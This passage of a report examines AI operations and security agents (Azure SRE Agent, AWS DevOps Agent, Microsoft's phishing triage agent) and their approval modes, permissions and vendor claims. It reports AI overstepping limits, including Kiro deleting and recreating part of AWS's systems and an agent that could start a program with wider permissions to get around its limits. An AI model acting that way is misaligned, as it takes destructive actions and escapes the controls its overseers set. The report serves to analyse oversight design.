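| Autopilot, simpler method | 31% | 131 |
| Autopilot, cost method | 23% | 98 |

The cost method killed tasks more often than the simpler method did, 0.013 times per task per day compared with 0.002. Google accepts this because a large job can usually lose a task and spread its work over the others, and the method seldom killed many tasks of one job at once.

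These are Google's own figures, and engineers had chosen which jobs used Autopilot, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A before-and-after comparison of 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot partly addresses this. Their unused memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162, and the number of days with any memory failure fell from 348 to 48. The sample includes only successful switches, though Rzadca and colleagues say most succeeded. Google ran randomized tests on small groups of jobs, but it couldn't do the same with large production jobs without their owners' consent.

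Google introduced new versions of Autopilot's method in stages. Engineers first simulated them on recorded workloads, then ran them on live data without applying their decisions. Next, they let a new version set limits for a small share of users in one cluster, where a failure would send traffic to other clusters. They then deployed it one cluster at a time, waiting several hours between clusters and keeping the option to roll it back. Job owners could see what Autopilot would have done before they signed up, and Google required that its limits be explainable to them. Google later turned Autopilot on for small jobs unless their owners opted out. By 2020, it managed jobs that accounted for more than 48% of the company's computing resources.

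Automatic limits can help with a memory leak like the one in the checkout program in the first section, but they can also conceal it. At Google, one new release leaked memory, tasks began to fail at about 5:30 p.m., and the on-call engineer didn't manage to raise the limit until 7:30 p.m. Rzadca and colleagues think Autopilot would probably have kept the service running while someone found the leak and rolled back the release. However, hard limits reveal leaks sooner, and most engineers in an internal survey preferred them for jobs they managed themselves. Another team spent weeks blaming Autopilot for failures before it found that its own program was writing to the wrong part of memory.

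### Predictions at Microsoft

Microsoft gave its learned models a smaller role. *Resource Central* (Cortez, Bonde and colleagues, 2017) examines how long virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud last, how many of them customers start together and how much of the computing resources they use. Those measurements are relevant to programs that manage the cloud, such as the scheduler, the power manager and the software that handles failing servers. Engineers often give such programs fixed thresholds, tuned on a few test workloads that may not resemble what customers run.

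Microsoft's Resource Central collects measurements from virtual machines and servers, learns from their past behaviour and supplies predictions to other programs on request. If a server needs repair, for example, a prediction that its last virtual machine will finish within the hour could justify waiting instead of moving the virtual machine. *Resource Central*, a short overview of the project, states that the system is in production in Azure's computing platform.

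No person approves each prediction, but the scheduler or power manager still decides what to move or stop, and engineers can program it to respond safely when a prediction is missing or doubtful. This makes the system easier to add to existing software than a controller that issues commands. A wrong prediction can still do harm, for instance if a scheduler packs a server too tightly because the model predicted that the virtual machines would stay idle.

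Google has done this kind of packing by predicting the peak use of a whole machine, which is usually lower than the sum of its tasks' limits because tasks seldom peak together. According to Google Research's publications page for Krzysztof Rzadca, this raised the machines' usable processor capacity by 10% to 16%, compared with reserving every task's full limit.

### A scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve

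In 2025 Google announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its method as a loop resembling natural selection. A language model writes variations on a few simple programs, an automatic test scores them, and the better ones become the starting point for further variations. Google used AlphaEvolve to search for a function that would help Borg choose a machine for each new task.

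A scheduler tries to avoid leaving resources that no task can use. Suppose a task needs 4 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 64 GB free, while machine B has 8 cores and 16 GB free. Putting the task on A leaves 56 GB of memory but no cores, so no other task can use that memory. Putting it on B leaves exactly enough room for a second such task, and A can still take a third. The scheduler makes these choices constantly and can't work out every future arrangement, so it needs a quick way to score how well each machine suits a task.

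The search needs an automatic test, and nobody would try thousands of unproven rules on live clusters, so a simulator can replay recorded workloads and count how much capacity each rule leaves stranded. The result depends on what the simulator includes. If it ignored the time needed to move data between machines, for example, a rule could score well and still slow real services down. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports a related problem among experts who used AlphaEvolve in mathematics. They had to supply a problem statement and a starting program, then spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to write down. The building managers in Luo and colleagues' study had much the same difficulty.

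Google says the new function recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, a figure that *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) repeats. In a fleet of a million machines, that would be the capacity of 7,000 machines. The gain per machine is much smaller than Autopilot's, but a scheduling rule applies almost everywhere and takes almost no resources to run.

The language model is used only before deployment and doesn't place tasks. Borg runs a simple function that engineers can read, test on difficult cases, and remove if it causes problems. Engineers couldn't inspect a neural network line by line and would find it harder to trace the cause of a bad placement, though the network might score machines as well or better. The function is also as predictable as an autoscaler's formula, and prompt injection can't affect it.

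People can therefore review the rule once, before Borg starts using it. Every placement Borg then makes with the rule is a pre-approved action, so human involvement would look very different depending on whether one counts approvals or actions. A single review is reasonable for a rule short enough to understand, but a mistake the reviewers miss will affect every cluster that uses the rule. Starting in one cluster and waiting before moving to the next, as Google does with Autopilot, would limit that harm.

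### How far the lesson carries over to language-model agents

Each of these systems can only make a fixed kind of adjustment, to a water temperature, a memory limit or a machine's score, so engineers could set bounds on each action in advance. A language-model agent with access to a cloud's control plane can create, change or delete many kinds of resources, in any order. An agent restricted to a fixed list of runbooks can still pick the wrong one.

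The results were also easy to measure. A meter shows within minutes whether a new setpoint saves energy, and Luo and colleagues could repeat their tests often enough to compare controllers under similar conditions. By contrast, if a security agent disables an account and nothing further happens, the action may have stopped an attacker or locked out a legitimate user who was travelling. A team may need a long investigation to find out which, and it won't have thousands of comparable cases from the same week.

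Machine-learned systems for cooling and scheduling had existing controllers to fall back on. A chiller plant can return to its ordinary rules in moments, and a large job can survive the loss of one task. When an agent stops halfway through repairing an outage, the fallback is usually an on-call engineer, who must first work out what the agent has already changed. In security operations, attackers also adapt to get past the agent, a problem that doesn't arise in cooling.

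Teams that deploy agents can still copy much of the method, including trial runs in which the agent's decisions are not carried out, gradual rollout, and separate software that checks every command. The method should work best for actions like those in this section, such as adding copies of a program or raising a memory limit, whose effects are quick to measure and easy to reverse. It offers much less assurance for deleting data or changing permissions.

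Preparing a learned controller also takes a lot of work. Luo and colleagues found no standard algorithm that worked without major changes, and they needed long discussions with cooling specialists to control two buildings. Language-model agents are appealing partly because a company can connect them to a new system with far less preparation. But Google and its partners found conflicting rules, bad sensors and models that failed to account for their own actions during that preparation, and a team that skips it may discover similar faults only after the agent has acted.

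## AI agents that investigate and repair faults in cloud systems

Microsoft and AWS both sell language-model agents that investigate outages in their customers' cloud systems. Microsoft's is called Azure SRE Agent. AWS released its DevOps Agent as a preview in December 2025 and announced a successor, AWS Ops Agent, a year later. Both companies' agents can read logs and settings without human approval. Whether they can also make changes depends on the product, its version and several settings, and the defaults aren't always what the vendor recommends.

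### From alarm to stored lesson

Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes how AWS DevOps Agent traces faults in AWS Network Firewall, a service that filters the traffic entering and leaving a customer's network. In one example, a list of forbidden domains blocks traffic the application needs. This could happen to the online shop from the first section if someone mistakenly added the domain of the outside company that handles its card payments.

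Failing payments set off an alarm. A small program signs the alarm message and forwards it to the agent, which starts investigating. An investigation can also start from a support ticket or when an engineer types a description of the problem. If several alarms concern the same fault, the agent links the duplicates to one investigation, and AWS says the agent doesn't automatically start separate investigations for them.

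The agent works from a map of the system that shows which parts depend on which. It builds this map from sources such as metrics, logs and program code. The agent can't examine a part that its account has no permission to read, such as a restricted database, even if that part is on the map and contains the fault.

The agent then runs its queries. For a firewall fault, it reads the firewall's logs and rules, records of network traffic, the routing tables, and CloudTrail, AWS's log of who requested which change. *What's new*, AWS's list of changes to the product, includes fixes from May and June 2026 for problems at this stage: log queries that covered the wrong dates, an agent that kept repeating the same failing request, and investigations of very large logs that failed without warning. An engineer who reads only the agent's conclusion could easily miss that it had searched the wrong dates.

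In the payment example, the firewall log shows blocked traffic to the payment company, and CloudTrail shows that someone changed the list a few minutes before the first failure. The agent hypothesizes that the new entry caused the outage. The timing makes this very likely, but the right repair is less obvious because the security team may have blocked the domain on purpose after hearing that attackers had broken into the payment company. The agent can compare the change with the customer's code and recent deployments to find the intended design, but code that includes a rule often omits the reason for it.

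The agent then proposes a plan. According to AWS, a plan contains the actions that should end the incident, a way to check that they worked, and a way to reverse them. Depending on the product and its settings, the agent carries out the plan itself, waits for approval, or leaves the work to an engineer.

After an investigation, the agent stores what it found. Since June 2026, AWS DevOps Agent has by default kept a record of recurring causes for each alarm, and since September it has also recorded engineers' corrections to past investigations. These records can save the next investigation a lot of time, but an error in one could mislead every later investigation of the same alarm until somebody notices.

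### The agent's account

Azure SRE Agent uses a managed identity, an account that Azure issues to a program so that nobody has to store a password for it. By default, this identity has the Reader role, so it can't change anything. AWS DevOps Agent uses a role in the customer's AWS account, and AWS attaches a policy that gives the role the read permissions needed for investigations. The agent also gets read-only access for programs running on Kubernetes, according to AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent*.

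A company with many agents also has to know which agent took each action. If several agents share an account, a log can show only that one of them acted. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS has announced IAM for Agents, a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity.

### Microsoft's memory alert

Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* works through an incident much like the memory leak in the checkout program. At 3:47 a.m., the paging service PagerDuty raises an alert about high memory use on a production web service called prod-api. In Review mode, Azure SRE Agent does the following:

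1. Mark the alert as acknowledged in PagerDuty.
2. Query the monitoring data, which show memory at 94% after a two-hour climb.
3. Check the deployment history, which shows no recent release.
4. Search its records of past incidents, which show that a restart resolved a similar problem on 15 January.
5. Post this evidence and a proposal to restart the service, with two buttons, Approve and Deny.
6. If someone presses Approve, restart the service.
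7. Check memory again, find it at 42%, and mark the incident as resolved.

In Autonomous mode, the agent restarts the service without waiting for an answer at step 5, and then reports what it did.

In Review mode, the agent investigates the fault for the engineer but can't repair anything until one of its administrators approves. Microsoft nevertheless presents this mode as something the agent handles while the engineer sleeps. The agent's first step, acknowledging the alert, might delay the approval, because PagerDuty normally stops paging people once an alert has been acknowledged. A team that uses Review mode at night therefore needs to make sure the approval request wakes an administrator.

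The final check is also weak, because a memory reading taken straight after a restart can't rule out a leak, and Microsoft's example doesn't explain why memory was rising. According to the evidence the agent posts, the rise began at 1:30 a.m. If memory was at 42% then, it took 2 hours and 17 minutes to reach 94%, and at the same rate the next alert would come soon after 6 a.m.

According to the January record, a restart ended the earlier alert, but a second alert with the same symptoms suggests that the restart didn't remove the cause. The agent should have doubted that another restart would fix the problem, but it treats the record as a reason to restart again. If it stores this incident as another success, it will have even more reason to choose a restart next time. In Autonomous mode, the service could restart every few hours for weeks while nobody looked for the leak, although each restart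 would appear in the agent's reports.

A restart could still be the right choice at 3:47 a.m., since it keeps the service running until morning. The agent can also create a work item, and a team could instruct it to do so after every restart so that engineers can look for the cause when they have time.

### Review and Autonomous defaults

As of October 2026, Microsoft's *Run Modes* lists Review as the default mode for a new agent and Autonomous as the default for scheduled tasks and incident response plans, which contain a team's instructions for handling incidents. The agent's general mode applies only where a plan or task has no mode of its own.

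An administrator could therefore see "Review" on the agent's settings page, create a response plan without changing its autonomy level, and end up with a plan that acts without approval. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for incidents on test systems, daily health checks, and reports on cost and usage.

The Reader role initially prevents an Autonomous plan from changing anything in Azure. If an administrator then grants the agent write permission to carry out approved repairs, every plan and task in Autonomous mode gets that permission too. Switching the agent's general mode back to Review would not take an existing scheduled task out of Autonomous mode, because each task keeps its own setting.

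Microsoft suggests starting in Review mode, watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and then switching to Autonomous mode for the types of incident where the team always approves them. This resembles the trial runs that Google used for Autopilot, but approvals are weaker evidence that the agent's proposals are sound, because an engineer who approves twenty restarts in a row may be doing so out of habit, without checking each one.

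### Actions that Review mode does not cover

In review mode, the agent asks for approval only before making changes to Azure infrastructure, which include Kubernetes commands. It takes other actions immediately, such as reading Azure resources, sending an email, posting a message in Microsoft Teams or querying an outside data source. It could therefore email the wrong customer list without approval, and nobody could recall the message.

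The agent can also start workflows in GitHub Actions, a service that many companies use to test and deploy software. Microsoft doesn't list these workflows among the actions that need approval in Review mode. If they don't need approval, an agent that has to ask before restarting one server might be able to start releasing new software without asking. Customers can close such gaps with rules that allow a particular tool, deny it or require approval for it, and these rules override the run mode. Customers can also add checks that run before or after a tool call.

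In both modes, the agent refuses to run delete commands or any command for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and encryption keys. It also leaves a resource alone if an administrator has put a read-only lock on it. The agent can use any other command in Azure's command-line tool if its identity has the permission. Microsoft's examples of write commands include resizing a virtual machine and assigning a role, which gives permissions to an account. The company advises customers to start by granting write access to a single resource, to go no wider than one group of resources in production, and to grant access to a whole subscription only for development and testing.

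The agent can sometimes exceed its identity's permissions, however. If Azure refuses a command because the agent lacks permission, the agent can ask to use an administrator's permissions instead. The usual "Approve action" button is then replaced by one labelled "Grant permissions", and once an administrator clicks it, the agent runs the command again with that person's credentials. The result names the person who granted them. This is convenient when a repair needs one unusual permission, but an administrator who clicks without much thought may override a limit that a colleague set deliberately.

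### AWS DevOps Agent, from advice to approved changes

AWS first released its DevOps Agent as a preview that couldn't make repairs. AWS (2025) said the agent triages incidents and guides teams to a resolution. According to The Hans India's *AWS Unveils DevOps Agent*, AWS vice president Swami Sivasubramanian said a report with a preliminary investigation and a suggested remedy would be ready by the time the on-call engineer joins. AWS advised customers to give the agent read-only permissions. The consultancy CloudKeeper tried the preview and wrote that it didn't carry out repairs or runbooks, and couldn't restart a service or switch to a backup.

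During the preview, AWS's *DevOps Agent IAM permissions* already listed a permission to approve a mitigation plan. Approval didn't let a read-only agent carry out the plan, so an engineer still had to make the change.

AWS DevOps Agent became generally available on 31 March 2026. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* still described an agent that finds a root cause and proposes a plan, although AWS (2026) announced that it "resolves and proactively prevents incidents", which sounds as if it makes repairs itself. The new release could investigate systems on Azure and on customers' premises, and suggest changes to program code. Engineers could also retrieve a plan through Kiro, AWS's coding agent, and apply the fix from there, in which case Kiro or the engineer made the change rather than DevOps Agent.

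On 25 August 2026, AWS added "directed actions", operations that a user explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are available by default, but an administrator has to enable those that create or change resources. Takayama (2026) tested the feature three days later in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, and writes that all earlier updates to the agent's permissions had only extended what it could read.

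A change to a customer's AWS resources has to pass several checks:

- An administrator has given the agent a second role, separate from the one it uses to read, and that role permits the operation.
- AWS has put the operation on its list of supported actions.
- An operator approves this particular operation.

The agent then receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and the resources it affects. This limits the harm that a very broad role could cause. AWS's ready-made policy for the role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows every operation on every resource, except in nine services that mostly manage identities, accounts and credentials. In those services, it allows only a few read operations. Customers can write a narrower policy.

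The agent refuses some operations even if the role permits them and the operator approves. For example, it doesn't delete resources, so operators have to delete them with their own credentials. The precaution seems sensible, since Kiro deleted and recreated part of AWS's own systems in December 2025, as Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*. DevOps Agent also refuses to change permissions boundaries, which cap the permissions an account can have, or to hand a role to another service. Otherwise it might start a program with wider permissions than its own and use it to get around its limits.

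Takayama tried the feature on two faults from an AWS demonstration. In the first, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and wrote a repair plan, but it couldn't restore the rule because that operation wasn't on AWS's list, even though the agent's role allowed it. The second fault was a missing network route. The agent asked for approval, and once Takayama gave it, the agent added the route and the application recovered. These tests provide little evidence of how the agent would handle real outages, which are usually messier than a demonstration with one deliberate fault.

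AWS requires an operator to approve every directed action that changes something, whereas Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has a mode in which it changes production systems without approval. AWS also records each approval in CloudTrail under the operator's name. Developers on Reddit had complained that AWS's agent lacked an accountability model when it became generally available, according to InfoQ (2026). The record shows who is accountable, but that person may have had only a minute or two to check a plan that the agent based on thousands of log entries.

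### AWS Ops Agent

AWS presented AWS Ops Agent at its re:Invent conference in December 2026 as the next version of DevOps Agent. According to an automatically written news report (MarketBeat, 2026), the agent is generally available, can review changes before they reach production, and can help investigate and resolve problems. Its functions for networks and cloud cost management are in preview.

AWS (2026) had already added change review to DevOps Agent as a preview in June. The announcement alone doesn't establish the more important point, whether Ops Agent still needs approval for every change. "Help resolve" could mean that the agent proposes a repair or that it makes one, and MarketBeat doesn't specify which. AWS had introduced the approval rules for DevOps Agent less than four months earlier, so its successor may well have kept them.

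AWS also has a separate agent for managing costs, the AWS FinOps Agent, which is in preview. According to AWS's *Agent guardrail controls*, it can read cost data without approval, but the only changes it can make are creating an issue in the project-tracking program Jira, commenting on one, or posting a message in Slack. A mistake would produce a misleading ticket or message but would not change the customer's servers.

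### Vendors' claims about repair time

Vendors promote these agents mainly with claims about speed. AWS reports that customers and partners who used the preview had up to 75% lower MTTR, 80% faster investigations and 94% root-cause accuracy. "Up to" means that the typical reduction in MTTR was smaller. AWS doesn't say how many incidents the figures cover, how it chose those incidents or who decided whether a diagnosis was right.

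AWS's announcement also describes individual cases. At Western Governors University, an online university in the US, the agent helped to resolve one disruption in 28 minutes, 77% less than the two hours the team estimated it would otherwise have taken. AWS calls this an improvement in MTTR, but MTTR is an average, and this compares a single incident with an estimate. At Zenchef, which makes software for restaurants, an investigation took 20 to 30 minutes, compared with an estimated one to two hours by hand. AWS puts the saving at about 75%, but it could be anywhere from 50% to 83% given those ranges. The figure also excludes the repair, which the agent handed over to an engineer.

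Faster diagnosis shortens only part of an incident. Suppose an outage lasts two hours, half of which engineers spend looking for the cause. If the agent cuts that hour by 80%, it saves 48 minutes, and the outage is 40% shorter. In general:

reduction in repair time = share of time spent on diagnosis × reduction in diagnosis time

An 80% cut in diagnosis time would lower MTTR by 75% only if diagnosis took up about 94% of the incident. Diagnosis could come close to that share if nobody knew where to look and the repair was a one-line change. In Microsoft's illustration of work without an agent, however, the investigation takes five minutes and the repair another ten. Cutting the investigation by 80% would save four of those fifteen minutes, or 27%. Agents can also save time in other ways, such as by starting before the engineer reaches a computer, but the published figures don't separate these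 effects.

A fair comparison would assign incidents at random to engineers with and without the agent, or alternate between the two, as Luo and colleagues did with cooling controllers. It would count every incident, including those in which the agent found nothing or misled the engineers. Repair time should be measured until the fault has stayed away for some time. Experts who hadn't seen the agent's answer would need to establish the true cause, because reading a plausible explanation first can bias their judgment. The comparison should also include the time engineers spend checking the agent's work and the agent's price, as AWS bills for every second that DevOps Agent works.

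AWS suggests a simpler test, in which a customer has the agent investigate an incident from the past 30 days and compares its findings with the team's. The test is easy to run and puts nothing at risk, but it probably favours the agent, because the records may by then include information that the engineers who handled the incident didn't have, such as a ticket giving the cause or a deployment log showing which release the team rolled back. A customer could make the test fairer by hiding everything written after the first alert.

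Tests on artificial faults with known causes avoid some of these problems, and researchers have published several for operations agents.

### What each product may read, propose and change

| Product and setting | May read | May propose | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent, Review mode | Azure resources within its permissions, except through Key Vault commands, and connected tools | A repair, with the evidence for it | Azure resources, after an administrator approves; it can send emails and messages without approval |
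| Azure SRE Agent, Autonomous mode | The same | Work items for engineers, as an alternative to direct repair | Azure resources within its permissions, without approval, except by deletion or Key Vault commands |
| AWS DevOps Agent, December 2025 to August 2026 | AWS resources within its permissions, and connected tools; also Azure and customers' own sites from March | A plan to repair the fault, check the result and reverse the change | No AWS resources under the recommended read-only permissions; it can post findings to tickets |
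| AWS DevOps Agent, since 25 August 2026, default settings | The same | The same | The same |
| AWS DevOps Agent, since 25 August 2026, with changes switched on | The same | The same | AWS resources through supported operations, each with an operator's approval; no deletions |
| AWS Ops Agent, December 2026 | Changes awaiting release, and information about incidents | Help with investigating and resolving faults | MarketBeat's report does not specify |

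## AI agents that triage security alerts and contain attacks

If a triage agent wrongly classifies an alert as harmless, nobody investigates and the attacker carries on. A containment system that mistakes a legitimate account for a compromised one locks out an employee or stops a program the company needs. Microsoft automates both triage and containment, in separate products. Its phishing agent closes the alerts it classifies as harmless and leaves the dangerous ones to an analyst. Its attack disruption system acts without approval when it detects an attack in progress.

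### Microsoft's phishing agent

Attackers send phishing emails to trick people into giving away passwords or running harmful software. Many companies ask their staff to report suspicious messages, and analysts have to sort through the reports, most of which are about newsletters and other harmless mail.

According to Microsoft, the Phishing Triage Agent, which runs on a language model, starts when an employee's report of a suspicious email creates an alert. The agent assigns the alert to itself, then uses several tools to analyze the email's text, open its links and attachments in an isolated environment, examine screenshots, look up known threats and search the customer's other security records. It then classifies the report as a true positive or a false positive.

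The agent closes the alert without asking anyone if it judges the email harmless, and leaves the incident open for an analyst to investigate if it judges the email malicious. It needs permission to read reported emails and manage alerts, but not to delete mail or disable accounts. A customer can also connect the agent to an existing user account, which gives it all of that account's permissions, but Microsoft recommends creating a separate identity for it.

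The agent provides a written explanation of every verdict and a diagram of its steps. An analyst who disagrees can change the verdict and give a reason. The reason goes only into a record for auditors unless the analyst chooses to use it to teach the agent. In that case, the software turns the reason into a general lesson, shows the lesson to the analyst, and applies it to similar emails in future. Microsoft recommends precise feedback, for example that any email claiming to come from the benefits provider must use a particular address. It warns against broad feedback such as "mass internal emails with attachments are phishing", which could produce many false alarms.

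In March 2026, Microsoft announced a broader version called the Security Alert Triage Agent. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, lists the new alert types in the public preview. The user account alerts cover password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts), accounts that may have been compromised by it, and suspicious inbox rules, which could include the mail-forwarding rule in the earlier example of a stolen account. The agent also handles more than 30 types of alert about containers, which many companies use to package and run programs in the cloud.

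Good results on suspicious emails may not carry over to alerts about inbox rules. The agent can open a suspicious link and see where it leads, but to judge an inbox rule it has to work out why someone created it, and the logs may not show the reason.

AWS offers a similar function in GuardDuty, its threat detection service. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty AI-powered investigations accelerate threat response (Preview)* (2026) describes investigations that examine the affected resources and up to 90 days of related activity. Each investigation ends with a verdict and a confidence score.

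### What "6.5 times" measured

Microsoft claims that its phishing agent "identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone". The figure comes from a randomized trial that Bono (2025) describes in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Microsoft (2026) attributes the figure to "independent" studies, but Bono works for Microsoft.

The trial used 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them to be malicious. Bono randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups, and each analyst triaged 25 emails. The control group had no AI help. The second group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and the emails it had flagged came first in the queue. The third group had the emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI system had sorted them. The analysts earned more if they were fast and accurate.

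The 6.5 figure is a ratio of malicious emails correctly identified per minute of analyst time. Because the product closes emails it judges harmless, Bono counted only the time assisted analysts spent on flagged emails. They went through all 25 emails in the trial, so the result is a calculation of how fast they would have been with a shorter queue.

Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. With 11 malicious emails among 93, an unaided analyst has to open eight or nine emails for each malicious one. The agent made no mistakes on this set, so an assisted analyst would open only malicious emails.

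The control group found 79% of the malicious emails and the assisted analysts found 88%, so the assisted analysts did not find 6.5 times as many in total. Even a perfect method could have found only about 1.27 times as many as the control group in the same queue.

Even this improvement depends on the agent's perfect score on only 11 malicious emails, which is weak evidence of its accuracy. An agent that misses one attack in ten would have about a 31% chance of catching all 11. Bono reports that the agent's precision and recall were close to 80% in Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. To see how analysts respond to mistakes, he gave each analyst one malicious email that the agent had supposedly judged harmless and one harmless email that it had supposedly judged malicious.

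Using these results, Bono estimated that the productivity ratio would fall to 5.0 if the agent's precision and recall were 80%, and to 3.1 if, in addition, 20% of the emails were malicious. At 80% precision and recall, the assisted analysts would find 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group, though the difference was not statistically significant after Bono adjusted for experience. But they would raise far fewer false alarms, with 88% of their malicious verdicts correct, compared with 42% for the control group.

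The trial is therefore good evidence that the agent saves analysts time, but little evidence that it finds more attacks. The control group's low precision suggests that the comparison may overstate the agent's benefit. These analysts didn't know Microsoft's usual correspondence, and 44 of the 167 had less than a year of experience. A company's own staff, working without the agent, might do better than the control group did.

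Microsoft also reports that the agent saves analysts at St. Luke's University Health Network more than 200 hours a month, slightly more than one full-time employee works. In its post, Microsoft doesn't explain how the hospital network measured the time saved or report how many attacks the agent missed.

### When real attacks are rare

An agent's usefulness depends heavily on how many of its alerts are real. Suppose an organization gets 4,500 alerts a day, as in Fuchs's example, and 1% of them are real. Suppose also that the agent flags 95% of the real alerts and correctly clears 98% of the harmless ones. All these rates are invented. On an average day, the results are:

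| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flags the alert | 43 | 89 | 132 |
| Agent closes the alert | 2 | 4,366 | 4,368 |
| Total | 45 | 4,455 | 4,500 |

The agent flags 95% of real alerts and 2% of harmless ones, but only about 32% of the alerts it flags are real because harmless alerts outnumber real ones 99 to 1. The agent is still useful, since analysts have 132 alerts to review instead of 4,500. At ten minutes each, that takes 22 hours instead of 750.

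If 12% of the alerts were real, as in Bono's emails, the same agent would be right in 87% of the cases it flagged. A customer therefore can't expect a vendor's precision on phishing reports to hold for failed logins, where real attacks may be much rarer.

Overall accuracy is even less informative. The agent in the example classifies 98% of all alerts correctly, but a program that closed every alert would score 99%.

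The agent also wrongly closes about two real attacks a day as harmless, or roughly 820 a year. When it labels an alert harmless, it is correct 99.95% of the time, so an analyst who checked a few dozen of these alerts would probably find no mistakes and conclude that the agent could be trusted.

### The risk of closing alerts automatically

Closing an alert only changes a status field in a database, and an agent needs little privilege to do it. But a closed alert normally leaves the analysts' queue and isn't investigated. If the attack was real, the intruder can keep reading mail or copying files until something else reveals them. An attack often sets off several alerts, so wrongly closing one doesn't always mean missing the attack.

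Mistaken closures are also hard to notice. If an agent wrongly disables an employee's account, the employee will phone the help desk within minutes, but an attacker has no reason to report a wrongly closed alert.

Bono argues that analysts gain little by reviewing emails the agent has judged harmless, because they tend to agree with it. When the agent wrongly judged malicious emails harmless, analysts who saw its verdicts missed 46% of them, while a control group that didn't see the verdicts missed 17%. The analysts who saw the verdicts still caught 54% of these emails, and nobody would have caught any if the emails had been closed automatically.

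The result could therefore also support having analysts review some closed alerts without seeing the agent's verdict. Reviewing all of them would cancel most of the time saved. Reviewing a random sample takes less time but finds mistakes slowly. In the invented example, an analyst who checked 100 closed alerts a day would find a real attack about once every 19 days. A team could find more by focusing on alerts about administrators' accounts, where a missed attack would do the most damage.

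The agent's explanations for harmless verdicts are also of limited help. In one of Bono's examples, the agent cleared a marketing email because it had found no suspicious requests, attachments or signs of malware, although the sender was new and its domain's reputation was unknown. An analyst can quickly check a suspicious link that the agent cites, but has to repeat much of the search to confirm that there was nothing to find.

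Analysts' feedback could make the problem worse over time. Analysts spend most of their time on the alerts the agent leaves open, so they will mostly correct false alarms. The agent may then learn much more about when to close an alert than about when to keep one open.

### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Containment has to meet a stricter standard than triage. If the agent in the example isolated a computer for every alert it flagged, it would wrongly isolate 89 computers a day. For 99% of its isolations to be correct, it would have to clear about 99.99% of harmless alerts while still catching 95% of the real ones.

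Combining signals helps with this. Suppose two independent detectors each flag 95% of real attacks and 2% of harmless activity, and software acts only if both of them flag the same event:

harmless events flagged by both = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%

real attacks flagged by both = 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90%

With the same 4,500 events, the software would act on about 41 real attacks and two harmless events a day. It would act on far fewer harmless events but also miss more attacks. But detectors are seldom fully independent. An employee who travels abroad with a new phone may set off one alert about the location and another about the device, though both have the same innocent cause.

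Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, a function of its Defender security suite, combines signals on a large scale. Microsoft describes three stages:

1. Combine signals from computers, user accounts, email and online applications into a single incident.
2. Identify the accounts and devices that the attacker controls.
3. Contain or disable them.

Microsoft says the system uses advanced AI models, but its stages run in a fixed order. In this respect, it is more like a classifier connected to a playbook than an agent that plans its own investigation.

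The system acts only when it has "high confidence" in an incident. Jeffrey Appel's blog quotes Microsoft as saying that its researchers keep the false alarm rate low by continuously studying thousands of incidents. Those descriptions are less precise than the 90% confidence target for Guided Response, so customers can't use them to estimate how often the system will lock out an innocent employee.

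To contain an attack, Microsoft's software can block an IP address or block traffic to and from a suspicious device, including one that doesn't run Defender. It can also contain a user, which makes protected computers refuse connections from that account, or disable the account. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, to disable accounts the software by default uses a powerful built-in account on the domain controller, the server that manages logins on a company's Windows network.

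In a ransomware attack that Microsoft describes, intruders had taken over a user account. Microsoft Defender linked signals from several products and flagged the account as compromised. About half an hour after the attack began, the intruders tried to use the account to encrypt other computers over the network from a machine without Defender. Computers running Defender were already blocking the account, so the encryption failed on them. Containing that account didn't remove the attackers, who tried again later that day with other stolen accounts. Microsoft chose this case, so it shows how containment works but not how often it succeeds.

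Isolating the wrong server can do more damage than isolating a laptop. If the software cut off a domain controller, for example, many employees could no longer log in. According to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities*, Microsoft has since added more selective containment for critical systems, based on each device's role.

In a post on Microsoft's blog, eyalh (2026) writes that the system can now also use data from AWS and the email security company Proofpoint. These extra sources may help confirm an attack, but mistakes in their data could also lead to a lockout.

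An analyst can undo an action by selecting the contained user or device on the incident page and releasing it, or by pressing Undo in a list of past actions. Microsoft advises customers to do this after they have dealt with the risk and finished the investigation. This is sensible if the attack was real, but an employee locked out by mistake may have to wait until analysts rule out an attack. Releasing an account also doesn't repair whatever failed while it was disabled.

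### AWS Continuum

AWS Continuum, which AWS released as a limited preview in June 2026, originally dealt with flaws in software before attackers could use them. Suppose the online shop's checkout program contains an open-source component with a flaw that lets outsiders read customers' orders. According to AWS, Continuum would handle it in four phases:

1. **Discovery:** collect reports of flaws from the customer's existing tools and run its own scan.
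2. **Prioritization:** check whether the component is in use, whether outsiders can reach it, and how much harm an attack would do to the business.
3. **Validation:** build a working attack and try it in an isolated environment.
4. **Mitigation and remediation:** recommend a change to the network, a change to a policy, or a patch to the code.

AWS (2026) says that a confirmed flaw first gets a fast, reversible mitigation within limits the customer has set. For the checkout program, this might be a firewall rule that blocks the vulnerable function. A permanent fix then goes through the customer's normal review and release process. This division makes sense because speed matters more for the mitigation and human review matters more for the permanent fix.

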